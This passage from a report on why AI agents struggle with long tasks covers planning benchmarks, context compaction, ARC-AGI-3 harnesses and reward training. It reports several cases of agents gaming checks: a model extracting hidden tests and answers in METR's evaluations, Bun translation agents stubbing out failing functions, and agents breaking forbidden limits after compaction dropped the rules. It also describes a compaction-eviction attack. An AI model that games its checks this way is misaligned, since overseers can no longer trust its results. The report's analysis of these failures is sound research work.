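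#### What the failure labels show

The researchers collected 3,132 trajectories, of which 1,995 were failures. A language model sorted the failures into seven types: planning errors, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, problems with the environment, forgotten constraints, early mistakes carried forward, and information lost because the agent's memory was too small. Planning errors include wrong individual actions as well as bad subgoals.

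| Domain | Trajectories | Success rate | Planning errors among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Simulated robot | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% |

Planning errors are the most common type of error in every domain. Their overall share depends heavily on the mix of domains, because operating-system tasks make up more than two-thirds of the trajectories and have by far the lowest proportion of planning errors.

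*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* also claims that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. However, its appendices break failures down by domain and by model, not by task length, so the published figures don't support this. The claim that forgotten constraints are a main cause of failure is also doubtful. In the breakdown by model, they could account for at most 2.5% of one model's failures and 4.4% of the other's, though a chart in the main text shows a larger share for the group of categories that contains them.

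To check the labels, the researchers compared the automatic judge with one human expert on only 40 failed trajectories. Agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61. Forty cases across seven types suggest that the judge recognises common failures, but they show very little about how well it recognises rare ones.

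#### Would larger models solve the problem?

HORIZON argues that larger models alone are unlikely to fix failures on long tasks, because the gap between models narrows once their success rates fall sharply. But any two success rates that approach zero will end up close together. A useful test would be whether larger models fail at a later point than smaller ones from the same family. HORIZON's curves cover only two models, which come from different families and were both released in 2025. A caption in the appendix attributes the failure counts to two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

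The choice of tasks may also make the first drop look steeper. For the web and operating-system domains, the researchers kept only starting tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes may have been lucky, and its score could not rise from there. The measured decline with length is still useful evidence about these two models. It remains unclear whether scaling would be enough, because METR's rising time horizons come from models that differ in training and harness as well as in size.

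### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Some researchers doubted that language models could plan, even when given every rule. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems that includes Blocksworld, the block puzzle from the start of this section. Kambhampati argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can suggest plans for other software to check.

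The early results supported him. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) recounts that standard models consistently failed on puzzles with more than a few blocks, even when they wrote out their reasoning. The puzzles required them to track every block's position over many moves that depended on one another, and to recover when a move made a later one impossible.

A variant called Mystery Blocksworld replaces the familiar names with unrelated ones while keeping the rules the same. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), it tests how far models rely on common-sense knowledge when they plan. A model that relies on remembered examples of stacking blocks should do much worse with the new names, which don't affect a program that searches through the rules.

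By 2025, models that reason at length before answering had improved on earlier results. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they consistently beat standard models on both versions. One of them, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to solve a Mystery puzzle. But *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, and concluded that the models still needed such programs for consistent results.

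*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against the sceptics. It tested models on problems from a 2023 planning competition, both with ordinary names and with every name disguised, and later added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a few fewer problems when the names were disguised.

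Gemini often recognised the original problem from its structure alone, so it may have remembered a suitable strategy. For instance, it identified Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, after every name had been changed. But it failed to identify four kinds of problem, and on these it solved only seven fewer in total when the names were changed. Memory of the original puzzles can't easily explain such a small drop.

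The general claim that language models can't plan no longer fits these results, though ability still varies between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems across four PlanBench sets without help, while GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% and varied widely from one set to another. Solving these problems can also take a lot of computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on disguised problems and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit.

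The sceptics are still right that a model's plan is not guaranteed to be correct. Conventional planners produce plans that are correct under the rules they are given, whereas a language model may produce a convincing but invalid plan. PlanBench also gives the model the starting position, the goal and the effect of every action. An agent moving a company's files to a new system has to discover most of these for itself. A model could therefore do well on PlanBench and still make an early mistake that ruins a long task.

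### Giving agents better plans and chances to revise them

One remedy is to have the language model translate the task into PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals, and let a conventional planner search for a solution. This raised GPT-5 mini's average on the PlanBench problems from 76.6% to 91.6% and made its results far more consistent across the four sets. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model that did much worse alone, solved every problem in three of the sets and more than 90% in the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it was already close to perfect.

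A planner can only solve the problem it receives, so if the model leaves out a rule during translation, the planner may return a plan that is valid for the translated problem but fails in practice. Many open-ended tasks have no agreed rules to translate. In a related method, the model writes a program to solve a whole class of problems. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found such programs competitive with conventional planners on easy classes.

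Search can also help without a formal description. On Blocksworld problems, *PlanU* (2025) found that small models did better with methods that explore several continuations than with a single line of reasoning. But search takes a lot of computation. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question even though it discarded weak options early. Search also requires a way to predict the results of actions without carrying them out. An agent can test ten versions of a program on a separate copy, but it can't send a customer ten versions of an email and then choose the best reply. Chen and colleagues report that models trained to predict an environment become less accurate over long simulations, which limits how far ahead an agent can usefully look.

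Training can move some of this work into the model. The agent trained with reinforcement learning almost matched FLARE without running a tree search at every step. Chen and colleagues' Plan-and-Act system trains one model to write plans and another to carry them out. The planner learns from successful task attempts to which its developers have added workable plans. This greatly improved performance on long web tasks, but a trained planner may not do as well in settings unlike those it learned from.

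Plans also need checking while the agent works. In a formal puzzle, a program can simulate each action and reject the plan as soon as an action breaks the rules. Elsewhere, the harness can record what the agent expects to happen, compare it with the actual result and prompt the agent for a new plan if they differ. PIVOT, another system in the survey, tries a plan and uses the results to revise the whole plan, because plans written beforehand often break constraints that only become visible during execution.

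More frequent replanning isn't always better. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used a third to a half as many tokens. The agents were doing well-defined tasks with data tools, where the results of actions are fairly predictable. Nobody has cleanly tested whether frequent replanning becomes worthwhile as the environment grows less predictable.

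Adding planning components can also cause failures. Chen and colleagues note that splitting a task into too many parts can leave each step with instructions that don't fit it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that extra software around the model did not consistently improve reliability. It also found that success on subtasks poorly predicted success on the whole task.

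## Remembering and learning during a task

An agent can start with a good plan and later lose the facts or instructions behind it. An employee who spends a week on a job remembers much of it without trying, because experience changes the brain. A language model's nearest equivalent to a brain is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights, and developers normally leave them fixed once customers are using the model. So an agent that spends six hours figuring out how a company's database works has the same weights afterwards.

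Chen and colleagues describe three places where a system can keep information for later steps: the context window, an external store, and the weights. If its weights are fixed, the system can use only the context window and external stores, such as files of notes.

### Three ways to lose an instruction

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up an online shop's slow database queries and adds, "Do not touch the payments tables." The agent works for hours, reading logs, timing queries and changing the database, and every result makes its trajectory longer. In the fourth hour, it finds that the slowest query reads from a payments table and that a small change to the table would fix it. Whether it leaves the table alone depends on whether it can still access and follow the instruction it received near the start.

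The harness may have deleted the developer's sentence about the payments tables. When a trajectory no longer fits in the context window, the simplest solution is to delete the oldest text, which includes the developer's original request. A harness can keep the opening message, but this doesn't help if the developer first mentioned the payments tables an hour into the work.

The sentence may also have disappeared in a summary. After compaction, the context might read: "Sped up searches on the orders and customers tables. Average page load down from 2.1 to 0.9 seconds. Next: find the remaining slow queries." This is accurate, and the agent could continue from it without noticing that anything was missing. The agent can usually rediscover a request to build something from traces in the files, but obeying a prohibition for three hours leaves no trace of it.

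Finally, the sentence may still be in the context window but, as a few words among thousands of lines of logs, have too little influence on what the model does. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this dilution from deletion by compaction. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* similarly has separate labels for forgotten constraints and for a memory that is too small. A larger context window helps against deletion but not dilution, while repeating the rule just before each action helps against both.

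### How much long inputs and many turns hurt

How well models use information in a long text depends on where it appears. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. When they moved that document from the beginning to the middle, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, fell by about 20 percentage points.

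Spreading instructions over several turns also causes problems, even when the total text is short. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than with a single complete instruction. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains very little of the fall.

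Laban and colleagues also ran each task repeatedly to measure how well a model did on a good attempt and how much its attempts varied. Performance on good attempts fell by only about 15%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the information, guess the missing details, and then keep those guesses when the user supplied the real ones.

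All 15 models are now old. An agent's turns also mostly contain tool results rather than new requirements from a user, so the experiment resembles agent work most closely when a person corrects or adds to a request while the agent is working.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a long input alone harms the best models less than it used to. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of a fuller context window on performance as slight. Developers still shorten the context well before the window is full to limit this harm, known as context rot. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends this shortening, called compaction, at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

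Agents may lose track of prohibitions more easily than facts. *Governance Decay* cites Gamage (2026), who found that models followed rules about what to leave out less often as a conversation got longer, and attributed this to dilution. It also cites Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), who found that coding agents broke rules about a program's structure more often as the list of requirements grew.

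### What compaction removes

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains why, after compaction, an agent doesn't return to the full history whenever it needs something. The history is too long to read at once, so the system would have to compact all of it again for every new question. The system therefore has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need.

A long run may also go through compaction many times. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, and the agent can't recover it once it is lost, the instruction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Small error rates compound over a long task in the same way.

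*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what happens when compaction removes an instruction from an agent's context. The researchers gave agents a legitimate task and an opportunity to do something unauthorised, such as an action the user had forbidden. They compared three versions of the context: the full original, a compacted version that kept the limits on what the agent could do, and a compacted version that omitted them. No model broke the limits with the full context or the compacted version that kept them. When the compacted version omitted them, agents broke the limits in 87% of cases.

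Compaction is therefore safe in this respect if the summary keeps the rules. The 87% violation rate doesn't show how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose four kinds of task that had already produced many violations and removed the rules on purpose. If ordinary compaction lost a rule in 10% of runs, for example, and agents then broke it at the same 87% rate, they would break it in about 9% of the runs that offered an opportunity. The agents also couldn't know the action was forbidden, so the result doesn't show whether they would knowingly disobey.

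It is harder to establish how often real summaries lose rules, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. Much of the context in these sessions was user instructions that existed nowhere else. When a benchmark task puts its requirements in files or tests, an agent may be able to find them again, so good benchmark scores after compaction may hide this loss.

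An attacker can also cause the loss deliberately. *Governance Decay* describes a Compaction-Eviction Attack, in which an adversary influences the summary so that it leaves out a legitimate rule. A common defence against hostile web pages and documents is to look for malicious commands hidden in them, but this attack works by omission, so the resulting summary may contain no suspicious command.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure compaction separately from an agent's other abilities. *CompAct-Bench* (November 2026) turns existing agent tasks into tests of how much compaction disrupts the rest of the work. Of its 200 tasks, 96 involve software engineering, 79 finding information on the web, and only 25 office work, where requirements are probably least likely to be written down in a file or a test.

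### Notes, retrieval and subagents

An agent can avoid relying on one summary by writing notes to a file. In the database example, it might write "don't change the payments tables" at the start and reread the file before every change. The note survives compaction and can carry over to the next session. But the notes cover only what seemed important when the agent wrote them. They also go out of date. If the developer later allows changes to one payments table, an agent that relies on the old note will leave the query slow.

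Retrieval keeps the full record outside the context window and lets the agent search it. This deletes nothing, but the agent needs a cue to search for the right thing. Before changing the payments table, it might search for earlier work on slow queries and get pages of timings that don't include the prohibition. Retrieval works better for questions that arise during the work, such as "what did this command return last time?", than for forgotten rules that the agent has no cue to look up.

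A main agent can also give part of the work to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns a short result. The main agent doesn't have to read the thousands of lines that the subagent read. But information can be lost in both directions. The main agent may ask for faster queries without passing on the rule about payments, and the subagent may report that all queries are now fast without mentioning which tables it changed.

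All three methods still depend on a model writing, finding or passing on the right sentence. The harness can store an important rule separately and insert it before every action. The developer could also give the agent a database account that can't change the payments tables, so the rule would hold even if the agent forgot it.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning on the job

Besides remembering its instructions, an agent in an unfamiliar setting has to learn how things work there and use what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols.

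The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An agent that tries everything until something works will need far more actions. People can solve all the games, but few play efficiently throughout. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above typical human performance.

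When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*), despite its long time horizon on METR's tasks. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better at first, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

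#### What the two harnesses keep

OpenAI had already investigated the effect of the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on these games than expected from its other results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

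OpenAI ran the same model but kept its private reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to solve the same puzzle repeatedly. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but it changed only what the model could remember, and it uses both settings in its ordinary products.

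According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its set-up by saying that one standard approach, with no provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons between companies fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both a standard set-up and a provider-specific one. The Standard harness works the same way for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's own memory features, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations.

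Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-percentage-point difference comes from the harness and how well the model works with it. The adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard result. On runs solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

More reasoning didn't make up for the lost memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. If the model wrote little private reasoning at the "none" setting, preserving that reasoning can't explain most of the gain, and the better record of earlier events probably mattered more.

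A model with low Standard scores may still be able to take useful notes. With that harness, Astra developed its own shorthand to record the state of a game and its next moves, such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a third set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs to solve a maze, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. But OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they may have had little practice in writing down everything they would need without that reasoning.

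Tools for taking notes don't help much if a model can't use them well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results on the public games from May 2026. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools, scored only 5.2%. DreamTeam, in which six agents shared files and built a working model of each game, scored 38.1%. The comparison is loose because the systems may have differed in more than their use of memory.

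#### Later scores

By November, several models scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize's results page lists the highest scores without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, gives some of the Standard scores that ARC Prize released in December.

| Model | Listed by ARC Prize | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
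| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini got their highest scores with provider adapters, and Claude Fable 5.2 probably did too. With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points but is slightly behind in the last column. Some models are evidently better than others at deciding for themselves what to write down. The best Standard score rose by almost 19 points between September and December. Faisal also reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's paper prize with a method that lets a model search its complete history with code.

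#### Whether the scores show general adaptation

There is a good case that agents do learn during a task. The main test uses games that ARC Prize has not published, so a model can't recall their solutions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which rules out success by blind trial and error. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised Astra's ability to solve new environments and how efficiently it learns.

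Some critics attribute the score to the test set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says researchers warn that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation, and describes the adapter as proprietary software that rivals can't use. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old messages are general features that contain no hints about the games, and Google's model later made a similar gain with its own adapter.

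A more serious concern is that a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the secret ones. The model would still have to learn each new game's rules, but part of its skill would be a practised routine for exploring small puzzles, which might not help with an unfamiliar accounting system. When Claude Opus 5 made its jump in July, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained it and that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes.

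ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and have closed goals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world.

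The scores show that a model with fixed weights can learn something new while it works, but not that it can learn a job, where the rules may change, results may take weeks to appear and nobody tells the agent when it has reached the next stage. An agent also keeps nothing from one game to the next unless the harness saves it.

### Is continual learning the main bottleneck?

Continual learning means improving with experience over weeks or months and keeping the improvement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025) that its absence is the main thing keeping models from replacing office workers. He wrote that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. When a user corrects a model's mistake, the correction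 is usually gone in the next session. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a milder claim on Patel's podcast in October 2025, naming continual learning as one of several abilities that models lacked.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once and leaves after the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. No student will play well, however good the instructions become, because much of the skill comes from practice and can't be put into words. Patel had also seen a coding agent undo an improvement they had worked out together, because compaction had left the reason for it out of the summary.

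The reply is that an agent doesn't need to change its weights if it can keep and find the right information. People also rely on documents for much of what their organisation knows. A model already learns from the text in its context, so better compaction, notes and retrieval might let that learning accumulate. OpenAI's experiment and the adapter results are good evidence for this view. Changing what the models could remember, without changing their weights, roughly tripled one score and raised another from 62.7% to 99.9%.

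But ARC-AGI-3 games are unusually well suited to written memory. Their rules are few and don't change, and Astra could record the state of a game in a line of shorthand. A maintainer's knowledge of a large program is harder to write down, and the gap between outside contractors and maintainers in METR's comparison shows that it matters a lot. Notes could close some of that gap, because some of what maintainers know is plain fact, such as which test to run first. It is unclear how much of the rest an agent could learn from text. Tasks that take hours can't settle this, and work that lasts for weeks, such as running a small business, is a better test.

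Both sides could be partly right. Context management may be enough for a long programming task whose state is mostly in files, while a job that depends on practised judgement may need lasting changes to the model. But training a model on new material can damage its existing skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that serves thousands of customers might also reveal one customer's secrets to another if it learned them. And each time an agent's weights changed, it would differ slightly from the system its developer had tested.

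## Work without a clear test of success

Notes and summaries help an agent during a job, but only training changes its weights. The training behind recent agents works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A program can check a bug fix by running tests, but it can't easily check whether an advertisement, a price change or a research paper succeeded.

### How automatic checks train an agent

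In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task receives a reward, a number that rates how good it was. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. The model attempts a task many times, and the check scores every attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

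One common method compares attempts at the same task with each other. If attempt i earns reward r_i, and the average for the group is r̄, every action in that attempt gets the weight

A_i = r_i − r̄

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times and passes the tests twice. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Every action in the two successful attempts gets +0.75 and every action in the six failures gets −0.25, so nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug.

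If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens more often as tasks get longer. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never recovers from an error completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, so almost every group of eight attempts contains a success. It completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time, so only about one group in twenty does.

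The formula also gives every action in an attempt the same weight. If an agent follows a false lead for 40 steps before it finds the bug, training reinforces the false lead along with the fix. This tends to average out over many attempts, because false leads also appear in failed attempts, but longer attempts require averaging over more of them. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which actions led to the reward.

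According to Chen and colleagues, the usual response is to add a signal at each step, such as a score from a second model that rates the agent's progress. But these scores depend on assumptions about what progress looks like. Chen and colleagues warn that if researchers use the same assumptions to train and evaluate agents, the evaluation may not reveal any errors in those assumptions.

Open-ended work also often has no automatic check of success. The results of a price rise may come late, people may disagree about whether an advertisement is good, and a customer may want something that nobody wrote down, such as code that other people can maintain. Developers can train on a substitute, such as first-week sales or another model's rating, but the agent then learns to do well on the substitute and not necessarily on the task itself.

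### Meeting the check and missing the task

Even tasks with automatic scoring can have this problem, as METR (2026) found in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In some attempts, the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

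The model's measured time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. METR considers none of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested to METR that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects weaknesses in the scoring more than skill at month-long work.

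Training on automatic checks could plausibly explain the cheating, because exploiting a check earns the same reward as doing the work. However, METR did not trace the behaviour to training, and it notes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

An agent can also pass the tests honestly and still produce work that isn't ready to use. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR judged that none of its code was ready to add to the projects. The code often lacked tests and documentation.

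METR followed this up in March 2026 by asking maintainers to review patches from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected patches written by people. The agents couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes. More dangerously, a security patch can pass every test and still leave the flaw in place.

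### A long task with a good test

When the tests are good enough, agents can complete very large jobs. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the job took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

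Sumner divided the job into small pieces, most of which had a check:

1. He spent about three hours with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections.
3. The Rust compiler, which rejects invalid code, reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents at a time worked through them.
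4. Agents fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms. On one of them, Linux, the suite makes about 1.4 million individual checks.

Bun's developers had written the tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked for both the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. An agent working on a failing file had a specific error to fix and could rerun the test to see whether the fix had worked.

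The agents still found ways to pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

The new version passed the test suite, but users and developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, mostly in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished builds, so those builds no longer updated the list. The team fixed all 19 faults, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of Bun's Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which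 supports Sumner's claim that the translation is in everyday use.

The Bun translation is weaker evidence about long chains of dependent steps, because the agents could translate many files in parallel. Sumner also chose the method, monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Above all, the old program already defined what the new one should do. If he had asked for a better design, the agents would have had no existing example to copy.

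### Open-ended research

Research rarely has an existing answer to copy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was designed for.

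Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

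The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the original authors had started with. But each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small set of artificial or hand-picked examples, and dropped it when the result was weak. It then did the same with less ambitious ideas. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent failed to build a detector from the model's internal signals and concluded that those signals could not support one. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

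An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts in 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they did not change course. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, even though the instructions included it.

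A reviewer's feedback is harder for an agent to use than a failing test. A compiler error usually points to a line, and the agent can check immediately whether a change has fixed it. If a reviewer objects that the examples are hand-picked, the agent has to decide whether to collect better data, narrow the question or start again, and it may need days to find out whether it chose well.

A weak harness could also have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. This agent found more realistic data but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

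Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Bias probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the AI reviewers identified many of the same faults. But the test may also have been unfair because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

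Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in any of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding honestly, although METR had caught the same model cheating on scored tasks. The model may have behaved differently because there were no hidden tests to extract, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

### Professional and business work

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on a wider range of jobs with a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). They built it from projects that professionals had already completed in 55 fields, including finance, law and manufacturing. On about 150 public tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% and Claude Code with Fable 5 completed 22.0%. Both scored zero on the 38 hardest tasks. Yet Codex with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark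 of tasks that agents do by typing commands.

This result complicates the explanation that agents fail for lack of a clear test, because nearly every task in Agents' Last Exam has one. For example, a program can score a design for a machine part by measuring how far its surface differs from a professional's version. But the agent can't see that version while it works, so it has to judge its own progress.

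An agent may also have had little training on similar tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that training covers work close to programming much better than specialised professions. Consistent with this, they found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, and that agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the profession's software. An agent's success may therefore depend more on whether developers had plenty of similar, checkable tasks to train it on than on whether its current task can be checked.

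AI systems have some ability in professional subjects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that they score 60% to 90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning.

#### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index relies on people to compare an agent's work with a professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The index contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which helped to create the index, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

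When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The first reports put Fable 5 slightly higher, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%.)

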